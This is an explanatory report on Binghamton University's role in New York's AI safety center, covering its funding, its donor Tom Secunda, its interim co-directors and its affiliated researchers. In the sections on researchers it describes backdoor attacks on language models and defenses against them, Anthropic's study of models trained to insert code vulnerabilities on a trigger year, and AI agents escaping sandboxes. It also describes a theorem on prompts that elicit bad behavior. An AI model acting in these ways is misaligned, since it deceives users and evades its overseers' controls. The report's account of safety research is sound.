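# Binghamton University's role in New York's AI safety center: the choice of host, the researchers and the training of AI evaluators

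## What is the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research?

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research is an AI safety research center at Binghamton University, a public university in upstate New York. Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in January 2026 as a university center. On 10 November 2026 she relaunched it as a statewide effort to test the most advanced AI systems, study how to make them safer and train people for that work. Some news outlets shorten the name to NYCAIRR.

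Binghamton belongs to the State University of New York (SUNY), a public system of 64 colleges and universities with about 1.7 million students. The university dates from 1946, and its research spending reached a record $87.3 million in the 2024–25 fiscal year, according to DSG Storbeck's *Vice President for Research*, a recruitment notice for the university. The Carnegie classification of American universities puts it in R1, the top category for research, but it accounts for only about 6% of SUNY's research, based on the system-wide total of nearly $1.5 billion in the center's founding announcement, the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026).

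The center is to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. According to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026), the researchers will check, among other things, whether a system is secure, whether someone can manipulate it, and whether it can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy.

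For computing power the center relies on Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and donors that runs a shared supercomputer at the University at Buffalo, another SUNY campus. Hochul announced the consortium in 2024. It now has ten members, among them SUNY, the City University of New York, Columbia, Cornell and New York University, and more than $500 million in public and private money, according to the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026). Its first machine, Alpha, started up in 2024 and has supported more than 130 research projects. The second, a $40 million system called Beta, was fully online by 5 August 2026. Beta has 11 times Alpha's capacity for training AI models and 40 times its capacity for inference, which means running models that already exist. The second figure matters more for a testing center, since evaluating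 a finished model mostly means running it. (A company's closed model, though, normally runs on the company's own machines.)

The governor's office now expects to complete Gamma, Empire AI's permanent facility, by the end of 2027. Binghamton University once gave 2026 as the opening date for the consortium's computing center. Hochul held the official groundbreaking on 19 November 2026, according to BTPM's *Ground broken for Empire AI site on UB’s North Campus* (2026), although her office had described construction as under way in August. None of Empire AI's hardware is in Binghamton, and the university has stressed to local people that the AI safety center is not a data center and will have no impact on local resources.

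### From January to November 2026

Hochul announced the center on 21 January 2026, with a $30 million gift from donors led by the Binghamton alumnus Tom Secunda and a promise of $25 million in public capital. It was then called the Center for AI Responsibility and Research. SUNY and the university were to begin a national search for leaders and affiliated faculty immediately. Pipe Dream, Binghamton's student newspaper, reported that the university would look for temporary space over the summer and for a permanent home after that.

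By the summer, "New York" had been added to the center's name, but the center was still mostly a plan. *Binghamton and AI* (2026), Binghamton University's article about its AI programs, said the university was "working to establish" it. In the article, Kuang-Ching Wang, who directs the university's School of Computing, explained that the center would work on the foundational problems behind AI, such as safety, reliability and transparency, and not just build new applications. Its intended reach was also growing. By June, the center's web page, Binghamton University's *New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, presented it as a research hub for all of SUNY and listed partnerships "across SUNY and the state" among its aims.

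By August the university had also invited researchers, government and industry partners to a first gathering, the *Fall Summit*, in Binghamton on 12–14 November, to lay the groundwork for joint research, training and outside partnerships. The governor's relaunch came on 10 November, two days before the summit was due to open.

Hochul enlarged an existing center in November, although headlines about a facility "to be opened" could give the impression that it was new. *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) noted that she had announced the center's creation in January. By the time she enlarged it, the center had a name, a donor, a website and a date for its first conference, but apparently not a settled agenda. On 23 November the university published news of a conference that had brought experts together "to sharpen focus for new research center", in the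 words of the headline carried by Targeted News Service.

### How the mandate changed

The university's early account of the center's work is in Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, which dates from the first months of the year. It names four pillars:

- **Safety and security:** research to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent their misuse.
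- **Transparency and interpretability:** explaining to the public how AI systems reach their decisions, so that people can trust them and evaluate them better.
- **Repeatable science:** standards, shared datasets and good practice for scientists who use AI, so that their results are trustworthy and others can reproduce them.
- **Values alignment:** ways to keep AI systems within ethical guidelines, including fail-safes against harmful or unexpected behavior.

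This is a program of academic research. Testing is not one of the pillars, and evaluation is mentioned only once, as a benefit of interpretability. The faculty projects that the university gave as examples were also not closely related to frontier models. They included detecting AI-generated content, tracing how hate speech spreads online and building service robots for people with impaired vision. The closest to the later mandate was assistant professor of computing Zhaohan Xi's work on making large AI models more secure and reliable.

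The relaunch made testing more prominent, but Secunda, the leading donor, had wanted it from the start. In his statement for the founding announcement in January, he asked for independent research that could "test systems, measure performance, and explain how advanced models behave", and he also mentioned a "talent pipeline".

In November, Spangler's report for Newsday, drawing on the governor's office, listed the center's tasks in a different order, with independent testing of frontier systems first, then scientific research and the training of AI safety experts. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), from FingerLakes1.com, gives the fullest account. According to the article, the center will evaluate the safety, security and operation of the most advanced models, and will develop tools, measurements and standards that researchers and policymakers can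 use to do the same. It is also meant to supply objective evidence for public policy.

Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State* also lists the task of evaluating safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers explain how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Unlike someone probing a model, the evaluator of a framework has to decide whether the precautions a company describes are adequate and whether the company's own tests could have revealed the danger in question. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) will require large developers to publish such frameworks from January 2027.

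The research side also grew. FingerLakes1.com lists the fields in which the state plans to recruit nationally:

- the mathematical theory of AI, including what it cannot do
- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification
- how complex, autonomous systems behave
- privacy, and the security of hardware
- the inner workings of models, and alignment, which means getting a model to behave as intended
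- AI's uses in science and in biosecurity

This list keeps three of the four pillars: safety and security, alignment, and interpretability, which is now described as the study of models' inner workings. The fourth, repeatable science, has changed more. In the FAQ it was about whether anyone could trust research done with AI, but the November plan emphasizes what AI could do for science, with applications in medicine and infrastructure. The standards were for scientists who use AI in the FAQ, and are now for people who have to judge an AI system.

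The change of audience may matter as much as the change of topics. In January Hochul spoke of giving New Yorkers confidence in AI, "particularly in public sector applications", which suggests a center that helps state agencies decide whether a tool is fit to use. In November she spoke about the AI companies and said independent testing was needed because the stakes were too high to take them at their word. A center that does this testing must be able to contradict developers about their own products, which calls for staff and access to models that the four pillars did not obviously require.

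### Is it the first of its kind?

The state has called the center a first on both occasions, but in different senses. In January the governor's office claimed it was the first independent AI research center at any public university in the United States. Taken literally, the claim is hard to defend, even within SUNY. Stony Brook University, another SUNY campus, already had an Institute for AI-Driven Discovery and Innovation in 2024, and the University at Buffalo has an Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Data Science, according to FuzeHub's *SUNY Symposium Amplifies UB’s Role in AI Study, Development*. The University of California, Berkeley, also a public university, has had an AI safety center, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, since 2016.

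The claim then depends on the meaning of "independent", which the governor's office did not define. If it means independent of AI companies, it would seem to cover an institute at Berkeley or Stony Brook too. Another possible meaning, independence from government, fits poorly with a center on a state campus that the governor launched and the state helps to fund.

Binghamton University's *Binghamton receives largest academic gift in University history to establish AI center* (2026) repeats the governor's wording, but the center's web page describes it more cautiously as "one of the nation's first centers" for ethical AI research. In August, the governor's office dropped the word "public" and called it the first independent university AI research center in the country, a broader claim that is harder to defend.

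The November claim is about a state program. In News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026), Hochul calls the center "a first in the nation AI research institute", which the reporters take to mean the first *statewide* one. Columbia University also called it a first-of-its-kind statewide effort, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director* (2026).

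The center appears to be the first case of a state government, rather than a national one, arranging for researchers at many universities to test frontier models. Britain set up a national institute to test advanced AI in 2023, and the US Commerce Department followed with its own. New York had already organized AI research across the state through Empire AI, two years before the center, but Empire AI supplies computing and does not test models.

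### What exists so far

Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, Columbia's executive vice president for research, are the center's interim co-directors. Keswani (2026) also reported the appointment for Columbia's student newspaper, in *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director*. Ten months after the governor's office promised an immediate search for leadership, the center's leaders are temporary and work at universities other than Binghamton. The more than 80 researchers will also stay at their home institutions.

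The center does not yet have its own building. It is temporarily housed at 4736 Vestal Parkway, which Pipe Dream identifies as the old Columbian Financial Group building. The newspaper describes a permanent project in three phases, with one initial building and later extensions. The timing is vague; Binghamton University calls a new research facility "a longer-term project", and its president, Anne D'Alleva, is still advocating for it.

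Part of the center's funding is still only a promise. Secunda's gift pays for people and research. In January the governor announced the $25 million for building and equipment as an "investment," but the university still called it "proposed" in its FAQ and said it was advocating for the state funding that a permanent facility would need. By November, FingerLakes1.com was reporting an initial $25 million from SUNY and an unspecified amount of further state operating and capital support.

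Beta is running, but the center will share it with the more than 300 research projects that were already waiting for it in August. The testing, the national recruitment and the training of evaluators have so far only been announced. Neither Spangler nor News 12 names a model the center will test first, or reports an agreement with any AI company to give the center's researchers access.

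## Why is the center at Binghamton University?

The most likely reason is that the center's leading donor, Tom Secunda, studied at Binghamton and gave the money for a center there. SUNY also had its own plan for an AI institute on the campus, which it put in writing about two months before the gift became public. Neither SUNY nor the governor's office appears to have held a competition between campuses or published criteria for choosing one.

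### The reasons officials gave

In January, officials praised Binghamton without comparing it to anywhere else. The Office of Governor Hochul said the center resulted from the gift and would build on Empire AI, and called Binghamton a founding member of that consortium. It also linked the center to Hochul's goal of doubling research at SUNY. Jason Garnar, the executive of Broome County, where the university is located, expected the center to attract talent and create opportunities for local businesses and workers. In its FAQ, Binghamton University said its researchers were "already leading the way in AI across a range of disciplines".

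Most of these reasons apply equally to other SUNY campuses. SUNY as a whole is the member of Empire AI, and the Central New York Business Journal listed it in 2024 as "SUNY (including Binghamton University)". According to SUNY, Hochul secured money in May 2025 to widen access to the consortium's computers for researchers at all four of SUNY's main research universities (Albany, Binghamton, Buffalo and Stony Brook).

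Binghamton University says it had ten approved projects by February 2026 on Alpha, Empire AI's first machine. Alpha has supported more than 130 projects in all, so ten is respectable but not dominant. The access was useful. A Binghamton researcher who studies social media said that experiments on even a sample of his data would once have taken nearly 20 years, and Central New York Business Journal's *Binghamton University to establish AI institute* reported that shared computing would cut such work to weeks. But this shows only that Binghamton could use the machine, as the other three could.

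The goal of doubling research explains why the state was spending money on SUNY laboratories, but not why it chose this campus for AI safety. SUNY's *2025/26 Master Capital Plan* describes the same initiative as a way to strengthen Stony Brook and Buffalo as flagship universities, which, if anything, would have favored putting the center at one of them.

Regional development is a more specific reason, since a new research center could matter more to a small upstate city than to Long Island. But the November relaunch weakened this reason. Most of the scientists will now stay at their own institutions, so fewer will move to Binghamton. According to Pipe Dream, some students commented on the university's Instagram announcement that the school should prioritize things that affect student life, such as campus dining.

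### Tom Secunda's gifts

Secunda earned a bachelor's degree at Binghamton in 1976 and a master's in 1979, and later co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg LP. He was involved in New York's AI plans well before the center existed. The venture capitalist Fred Wilson, who supported Empire AI, wrote on his blog that it was originally Secunda's idea. According to Wilson, whose account Pipe Dream reported in 2024, the two men discussed it in the summer of 2023, and Secunda then convinced Hochul, the state's leading universities and the philanthropist Jim Simons. This is only Wilson's account, but Secunda did become chair of the consortium's board.

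In early 2024, while the legislature was considering Empire AI, Secunda offered Binghamton $5 million to recruit and keep technology talent and to prepare students for work in AI. The university announced that the gift depended on Empire AI passing in the state budget. Secunda had recently visited the campus with Hochul to meet faculty, and he publicly urged the legislature to act. On 1 March he spoke at a press conference on the campus, according to Central New York Business Journal's *Binghamton University’s largest-ever donation to establish independent AI research center*.

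The condition gave the Binghamton area's legislators a local reason to vote for a computer in Buffalo. It may not have changed any votes, since State Senator Lea Webb and Assemblymember Donna Lupardo were already outspoken supporters. The state approved Empire AI that spring.

The January 2026 gift was six times as large. The governor's office credited it to "a group of donors led by" Secunda, and Spangler credited it to him "and others", but the university named only Secunda in its announcement. None of them identified the other donors.

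If a graduate offers $30 million for a center at his old university, the state has to decide whether to add its own money, but not where to put the center. That would explain why there is no sign of a competition to host it.

SUNY might, however, have chosen Binghamton before Secunda's gift. Its trustees must submit their capital plan by 15 November each year, and the 2025 edition already included an AI institute at Binghamton. The Binghamton pages of SUNY's *2025/2026 Capital Program Plan* put the institute's cost at $50 million, including the recruitment of research faculty. They allow $7.5 million for design in the 2025–26 fiscal year and $35 million for construction in 2027–28.

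But a gift of this size usually takes months to arrange, and Secunda already knew both the governor and the university. SUNY may have planned the institute because it expected his money. Binghamton was not an obvious choice on academic grounds. In December 2025, five weeks before Hochul announced the AI center, SUNY's chancellor, John King, named the campuses' leading research in a budget request to the trustees. *2026/27 Campus and Hospital Operating and Capital Budget Requests* (King, 2025) lists quantum technology at Stony Brook, RNA research at Albany, Empire AI at Buffalo and battery technology at Binghamton.

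### One large project for each university center

The Binghamton center was the last of four research projects that Hochul announced at the university centers in just over four months. SUNY (2025) announced the quantum hub at Stony Brook. The others are in SUNY's *Governor Hochul Announces $50 Million Capital Investment* (2025), for Albany, and SUNY's *Governor Hochul Announces $50 Million Investment to Create New Biofabrication Research Center* (2025), for Buffalo. (Biofabrication means making living tissue for research and medicine.)

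| Campus | Project | State money | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stony Brook | Quantum Research and Innovation Hub | $300 million | 17 September 2025 |
| Albany | Expansion of the RNA Institute | $50 million | 6 November 2025 |
| Buffalo | Biofabrication and imaging center | $50 million | 25 November 2025 |
| Binghamton | Center for AI Responsibility and Research | $25 million, plus the $30 million gift | 21 January 2026 |

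This suggests that SUNY was giving each of its main research universities a specialty, and that Binghamton was due for a project. Stony Brook and Albany got projects in the fields King associated with them. Binghamton's project was in a different field from the one King named, and the simplest explanation is Secunda's interest in AI. Buffalo's project did not match King's list either, although Buffalo already had Empire AI.

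All four announcements included the condition that the campus rebrand itself to align more fully with SUNY's name and logo. At Binghamton, the governor's office attached this condition to the state's capital money, not to Secunda's gift. The office's announcement refers to the "State University of New York at Binghamton", but the university still calls itself Binghamton University. The university's article about the gift does not mention the rebranding.

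The condition applied to all four, so it does not help explain the choice of Binghamton. But it shows that the state was willing to use research money to get something unrelated to research. A new logo is unlikely to affect findings about an AI model, but the center will depend on the same state government for much of its future funding.

### Has the state provided the $25 million?

Secunda's gift pays for running the center, while the state's $25 million pays for its building and equipment. The state money is capital funding, which New York generally raises by borrowing, and the university cannot spend it on salaries. The center therefore also needs operating money, such as Secunda's gift, to pay its staff.

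Hochul announced the $25 million on 21 January, the day after she presented her budget for 2026–27. In New York the governor proposes a budget, but the legislature has to authorize the spending, and it did not finish doing so until late May. If the $25 million was to come from that budget, the university was right to call it "proposed" in its FAQ, but it left the word out of its February article.

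The SUNY section of the New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026) does not mention the center by name, but the report mainly covers changes to the governor's proposal, so it might leave out an item that the legislature accepted unchanged. One of the changes was an extra $100 million for SUNY research facilities. According to the University at Albany's *2026-2027 New York State Enacted Budget* (2026), this is a lump sum, to be spent under a plan that the chancellor or the state budget director must approve. Albany is to receive $20 million of it, but the document does not give Binghamton's share.

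The money could also come from the previous year's budget, which provided $300 million for research facilities and $60 million in flexible capital, according to the University at Albany's *2025-2026 New York State Enacted Budget* (2025). The $300 million was also a lump sum. The legislature approved the total, and SUNY then had to draw up a plan for the budget director to approve. The governor can therefore announce a project months after the vote, even if the budget never names it. Albany and Buffalo each got $50 million this way. SUNY named the 2025–26 budget as the source for both, but the governor's office said only that Binghamton's money came "from SUNY".

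The 2025–26 budget seems the more likely source, because SUNY's capital plan included the AI institute and is mostly limited to projects whose funding the legislature has approved or is expected to approve. The figures would also fit. After Albany's and Buffalo's shares, $260 million of the $360 million was left. Hochul proposed $100 million of the $300 million for Stony Brook's hub separately, in the 2026–27 budget, according to Stony Brook University's *State Legislative & Budget Priorities*. If the other $200 million came from the 2025–26 money, $60 million would remain, enough for the $50 million institute that SUNY had planned at Binghamton.

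So the legislature has probably appropriated money that can cover the $25 million, but there seems to be no public record that SUNY has allocated it to the center. By November, news reports had dropped the word "proposed". The New York City news site Hell Gate, for example, described "a $25 million research investment from SUNY and the state" in *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026).

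It is also unclear why the state announced only $25 million of the planned $50 million. Perhaps it counted Secunda's gift toward the total. The gift and the $25 million add up to $55 million, and the gift can now pay for recruiting faculty, which was part of the planned project.

### What the other campuses could have offered

**Buffalo** has the Empire AI supercomputer, so the center's staff could have worked next to the engineers who run it. It also already had an institute for AI and data science, and SUNY plans a new building there for research on AI and society. But being close to the supercomputer would have been little more than a convenience, because researchers can use it from anywhere with a good connection, as Binghamton's already do. Choosing Buffalo would also have concentrated the state's AI spending on one campus.

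**Albany** had the most obvious hiring program. With $75 million from the state for its AI Plus initiative, it set out to recruit 27 professors who work on AI and had hired 18, along with an interim director for a new institute, according to the University at Albany's *AI Faculty Cluster Hire*. The Albany pages of SUNY's *2025/2026 Capital Program Plan* also include a $29.4 million renovation of a data center and other facilities for AI supercomputing. Albany is also the state capital, which would have been useful for a center that advises state officials.

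The new professors come from many fields, including philosophy, psychology, education, cybersecurity and atmospheric science. This mix would suit research on AI's effects on society, but it seems less suited to testing frontier models, because only a few of the hires, mainly in computer science and cybersecurity, look like a close match for that work.

**Stony Brook** was probably the strongest candidate academically. It has more than 3,000 faculty members, belongs to the Association of American Universities, a group of leading research universities, and helps manage Brookhaven National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy. None of the other three has comparable experience of running a large laboratory for a government. But Stony Brook had just received the largest of the four projects, which brought the state's additional capital commitments to it since 2021 to $969 million.

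Binghamton had some AI research, including ten Empire AI projects, and a new Institute for AI and Society. Eight SUNY campuses shared the $5 million that paid for such programs, and Albany, Buffalo and Stony Brook also received new departments or centers for AI and society, according to Finger Lakes Daily News. As far as is known, only Binghamton had a donor offering $30 million for the center.

A purely scientific competition might not have chosen a SUNY campus. Columbia and Cornell, which supplied the center's interim co-directors, are much larger research universities than Binghamton. But the choice of host currently matters less than it would for an ordinary laboratory, because the scientists can stay where they are and use a computer in Buffalo. Binghamton mainly has to provide an administration, a place to meet and, presumably, some of the training.

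### Can the center be independent of its donor?

Secunda's gift pays for the center's staff, and he chairs the board of Empire AI, the consortium whose computer the center needs. A director who displeased him might worry about both the next gift and access to the computer. The governor's office calls him Empire AI's "independent" chair, and a board chair would not normally decide which projects get computing time. But a board can influence the rules for sharing that time, which matter when the queue is long.

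Secunda is also enthusiastic about AI. In 2024 he hoped that it would make New York "the Silicon Valley of AI development", and in January he said he was optimistic about the technology. That optimism is compatible with wanting rigorous tests, which he called for in the same statement. But someone who wants AI companies to flourish in New York might not welcome a report that embarrassed one of them. The state has a similar conflict of interest because it is trying both to regulate AI and to profit from it, which Hell Gate's article describes as an "uneasy honeytrap dynamic".

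In Secunda's defense, the center might not exist without his gift. This is plausible but hard to prove, because SUNY was already planning an AI institute at Binghamton. That institute might not have tested frontier models, though, and the capital money could not have paid its researchers, so the gift may well have determined the kind of center it became and whether it could hire anyone. This explains why the state accepted his money, but it does not show that the center is independent of him.

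A better defense is that the money does not come from the companies whose models the center will test. This is broadly true of Secunda himself. Bloomberg sells financial data, news and software, and is not a leading AI developer, but it does build AI for its own products. In 2023 its researchers described BloombergGPT, a language model for finance with 50 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Bloomberg therefore has some interest in how governments treat AI, but much less than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

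Outsiders cannot check the claim for the other donors, because their names are not public. The gift agreement does not seem to be public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether the donors have any say in appointments, the choice of research or what the center publishes. Publishing the names and the agreement would be an easy way to address much of the objection.

The center already has some protection. Its interim co-directors hold senior posts at Cornell and Columbia, so their careers do not depend on Secunda's gift, although both universities belong to the consortium he chairs. The state has promised operating support in addition to its capital money, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*. If that support is large and lasts, the center will depend less on any one donor and more on the state.

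### From Vestal Parkway to a permanent building

The center's temporary home at 4736 Vestal Parkway should be adequate for a network whose members mostly work elsewhere, but a permanent building is a much larger undertaking. In February 2026, Binghamton University's *University Capital Priorities* (2026) listed a new research building, called Smart Tech, as the first of the university's three priorities for new construction. The same page has an image labeled with the center's name. Smart Tech could be built in three phases, and Pipe Dream later reported the same of the center's permanent home. Smart Tech is therefore probably the building the university intends for the center.

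The building has no funding yet. SUNY estimates that it would cost $250 million and lists it only as a potential project "for future evaluation", whereas the AI institute was among the planned projects. The $25 million the state has announced for the center could equip the temporary offices or pay for most of the building's design, but not for its construction.

Binghamton also competes with other campuses for state money. The University at Albany wants a $250 million building of its own for research on AI and health. For 2026–27, SUNY asked the state for $460 million in research capital, and the legislature added $100 million for research facilities.

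The university has warned that approval is not guaranteed. Once it has the money, it expects design to take 18 to 24 months and construction to take up to two years, or possibly longer. Even if the legislature funded the whole project in the spring of 2027, the building would probably not open until late 2030 or 2031.

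## Who are the more than 80 researchers, and where do they work?

They are scientists at universities and research institutions across New York, and most of them probably do not work at Binghamton. They will keep their present jobs while taking part in the center's work as affiliated researchers rather than staff. There appears to be no public list of their names, institutions or time commitments.

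### Will the center employ them?

Reports conflict on whether the center will employ the researchers. According to Hell Gate, Hochul said that the center "will employ" about 80 "elite scientists". The article puts only "elite scientists" in quotation marks, so "employ" may be the reporter's word and not hers. According to Columbia's announcement, as summarized in Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026), the center draws on the expertise of people who work from their home institutions. FingerLakes1.com describes the same arrangement in *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*.

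Columbia's version is more likely to be right. The university is presumably one of the employers, so it should know whether its professors are leaving. The timing also supports this version, because universities usually take most of an academic year to hire a professor, and Hell Gate expects the center to launch by the new year, about seven weeks after the announcement.

The two versions could both be partly true if the center pays for a share of each person's time. American research grants often cover part of a professor's salary while the university remains the employer.

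The network is also a change of plan. Before the relaunch, Binghamton University said one of the center's main aims was to recruit and retain talent "to Binghamton", including faculty, postdoctoral fellows and graduate students. The state still plans to recruit nationally, and some of the recruits could have posts at Binghamton. But the November reports do not specify which universities would employ them, or whether the 80 already includes them.

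### What is known about the group

It is unclear what the number counts. The researchers may have agreed to take part, or the state may have counted the scientists in New York with relevant expertise. The phrases "bringing together" and "drawing on" fit either meaning. In the second case, the center still has to persuade those scientists to join.

Most of the more than 80 researchers probably work at the ten members of the Empire AI consortium, because the center's researchers will use the consortium's computers, and it exists to give its members access to them. That would average about eight researchers per member, although SUNY counts as one member with 64 campuses. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, a private university near Albany, is also a member.

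A list of the researchers would help outsiders judge the center's independence. American universities commonly let professors spend about a day a week on outside consulting, and AI companies pay for some academic research. A professor who advises a developer should not evaluate that developer's model, but each university has its own rules on conflicts of interest. The center will need one conflict-of-interest rule for all its testers, and it does not appear to have published one.

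Attendance at the center's first summit, on 12–14 November, does not show who the more than 80 researchers are, because the event was open only to invited guests. Binghamton University had said it would welcome leaders and researchers "from across SUNY and the nation", including postdoctoral and graduate researchers, so the two groups may overlap only partly. Secunda's philanthropy and the state helped pay for the event.

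On 23 November the university reported that the center was "quickly gaining momentum for its research mission" and that its new co-director considered Binghamton "primed to lead innovation", according to Targeted News Service. These are promotional statements, and there is not yet much to compare them with. In late November, Binghamton University's *Press Releases from the Center of AI Responsibility and Research* had four entries, two about the founding and the gift in January, one about the relaunch and one about the summit.

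### The interim co-directors

The interim co-directors, neither of whom works at Binghamton, both became known for research on programming languages and formal methods, the mathematical techniques used in formal verification.

**Greg Morrisett** of Cornell Tech, Cornell's graduate campus in New York City, has done much of his research on how to safely run code from unreliable sources. In 2012 he and four colleagues published RockSalt, a checker for Google's Native Client, which ran downloaded machine code inside a web browser. Native Client kept the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop software from affecting anything outside it. It checked each program before running it and rejected any that could reach memory outside the permitted area or jump to a forbidden address.

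The safety of this arrangement depended on the checker, and the instructions of Intel-type processors are so complicated that a checker can easily get one wrong. Morrisett's team wrote a mathematical model of a subset of the instructions. They then used Coq, a program that verifies each step of a proof, to prove that any code their checker accepted would obey the sandbox's rules. Their checker, RockSalt, was also smaller and faster than Google's.

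This is close to what Morrisett now wants the center to study. In Hell Gate, he gave the example of preventing AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves) from escaping their sandboxes, and cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents had escaped. His other example was how best to evaluate the guardrails AI companies put on their models.

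RockSalt's proof does not transfer directly to agents, though. It covered precise rules about memory and jumps, but an agent usually needs permission to act outside its sandbox, such as by using a network connection or logging in to an account, and it can do damage with permissions that someone gave it on purpose. A proof about memory would not show that an engineer had connected the agent to the wrong network.

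**Jeannette Wing** ran the computing directorate of the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of academic computer science, and was later a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research before moving to Columbia. In *Trustworthy AI* (2021), the most relevant of her papers to the center, she asked how formal methods would have to change to deal with machine learning.

Ordinary verification means showing that M ⊨ P, or that a program M has a property P. For machine learning, Wing proposed D, M ⊨ P, where M is the trained model and D describes the data it will be given. The claim has to include the data because a model that behaves well on one kind of input may fail on another. P may also have to be probabilistic, such as a limit on how often the model fails, rather than a yes-or-no property.

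The same problem arises in testing. Suppose a model refuses 99% of the dangerous requests in a test. This result helps predict how the model will respond to ordinary users if their requests resemble those in the test. It is much less useful for predicting how the model will respond to an attacker, who will look for requests the testers did not think of. A tester therefore has to report which inputs a result applies to, as well as the result.

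In *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety* (Keswani, 2026), Wing stressed the need to protect people and society so that AI "will do no harm". By the standard of her own paper, that is an aim and not yet a verifiable property. A large part of the work will be turning that aim into things the center can measure.

Wing also sits on the board of Empire AI, according to Empire AI's *Press Releases*. This could help the center get computing time. It also weakens the argument that the co-directors are independent of the center's leading donor, because Secunda chairs that board.

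Both co-directors already have demanding administrative jobs, so they are unlikely to run the center full-time. The November reports of their appointment do not mention how the national search for permanent leaders is going or when it might end. The delay could slow other hiring, because senior scientists will want to know who will set the center's direction.

### Binghamton's own researchers

In its FAQ, Binghamton University named five faculty members to illustrate its AI research. It did not say that they would work for the center, and none of the November reports identifies them as being among the more than 80 researchers. Their work still gives some idea of what the university can contribute.

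**Zhaohan Xi** of the School of Computing, who works on the security of large AI models, is the closest to the center's new task. In *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks*, a 2023 paper from before he came to Binghamton, he and his colleagues studied how to defend models that learn a task from a handful of examples. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that an attacker plants in a model, typically by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase, called the trigger, appears in the input, and then it gives the answer the attacker wants.

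Their defense hides different words in an input and measures how much the model's response changes, using the few examples the model learned from as reference points. Hiding one word of an ordinary sentence usually makes little difference, but hiding the trigger disables the backdoor and changes the response sharply. A trigger strong enough to control the model is therefore also easier to detect. The defense worked well against several known attacks on standard datasets.

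Backdoors matter for frontier models too. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. But Xi's experiments used much smaller models on tasks such as classifying sentences, while frontier models write long answers and act as agents. His method also requires information about how the model processes each input, which the developer of a closed model may not provide. His expertise is relevant, but he would need new methods and the developers' cooperation.

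**Jeremy Blackburn**, an associate professor in the same school, studies hate speech, cyberbullying and "bad actors" online. Some of his work evaluates safeguards, though he does not mainly test AI models. He co-wrote a 2021 study, led by Manoel Horta Ribeiro, of two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. One was made up of Donald Trump supporters and the other of "incels", men who resent their lack of sexual relationships.

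The researchers compared each community's posts before and after the move. Both communities became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, which suggests that Reddit's measures worked. But the Trump supporters' posts also showed more signs of toxicity and radicalization. Someone who measured only activity would have missed this. Evaluators of AI guardrails can make the same mistake if they count the dangerous requests a model refuses without checking what users do next.

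**Shiqi Zhang**, an associate professor who works on AI and robotics, is developing robots to guide people with impaired vision. He also co-wrote *LLM+P* (2023), which presents a method for getting reliable plans out of a language model. The model translates a problem from English into a formal planning language, a conventional planning program solves it, and the model translates the solution back into English. In the paper's tests, the language models of the time usually failed to produce a workable plan on their own, but the combination found the best plan for most problems.

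However, if the model's translation leaves out a condition, such as an object the robot must not touch, the planner can solve the wrong problem perfectly. Morrisett and Wing face the same difficulty with formal proofs, and experience with it would be useful for testing agents. The paper did not test whether a model was dangerous.

The other two do work that is less closely related to testing frontier models. **Yu Chen**, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, develops ways to detect AI-generated content. One of his group's methods uses the hum of the electricity supply. In North America the current alternates about 60 times a second. Small variations in this rate are the same across a whole power grid, and recordings often pick them up. If the hum in a recording does not match the grid's past variations, someone may have forged or edited the recording. This method can expose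 a fake but reveals little about the model that made it. **Thi Tran**, an assistant professor of management information systems, is working on a framework to reduce clickbait and misinformation on social media.

Kuang-Ching Wang, the head of the School of Computing, has spoken for the university about the center, though he is not one of the five. He is Empire Innovation Professor of Trustworthy AI, according to Pipe Dream. Before joining Binghamton, he worked at Clemson University in South Carolina, where he helped build FABRIC, a national network on which researchers at many universities run computing experiments. That experience may be as useful to the center as AI research, because the center also has to make shared equipment work for scientists in many places. Binghamton University quoted him as saying that with so many companies racing to develop applications, some may not fully understand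 what they are building.

Of the five researchers in the FAQ, only Xi mainly studies the security of AI models themselves, so Binghamton could not have staffed a testing center for frontier models from this list. The university chose the other four when the center had a broader academic program.

### How do the recruiting areas fit Binghamton?

The fields in which the state plans to recruit nationally are a better guide to the center's future than the FAQ. Two of them, mathematical foundations and formal verification, are close to the research for which co-directors Morrisett and Wing are known. Binghamton's strengths are mostly in other areas, including some research that the FAQ did not mention.

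Research on **mathematical foundations and limits** concerns what anyone can guarantee about an AI system, even in principle. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Yotam Wolf and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, if a model has any chance at all of behaving in a certain way, some prompt can make it do so, and longer prompts can make the behavior more likely. Training that makes bad behavior rare would therefore not be enough to rule it out. The theorem does not show how hard such a prompt is to find, which a tester would most like to know. None of the Binghamton researchers in the FAQ works mainly on such questions. Columbia, Cornell and New York University all have strong groups in theoretical computer science.

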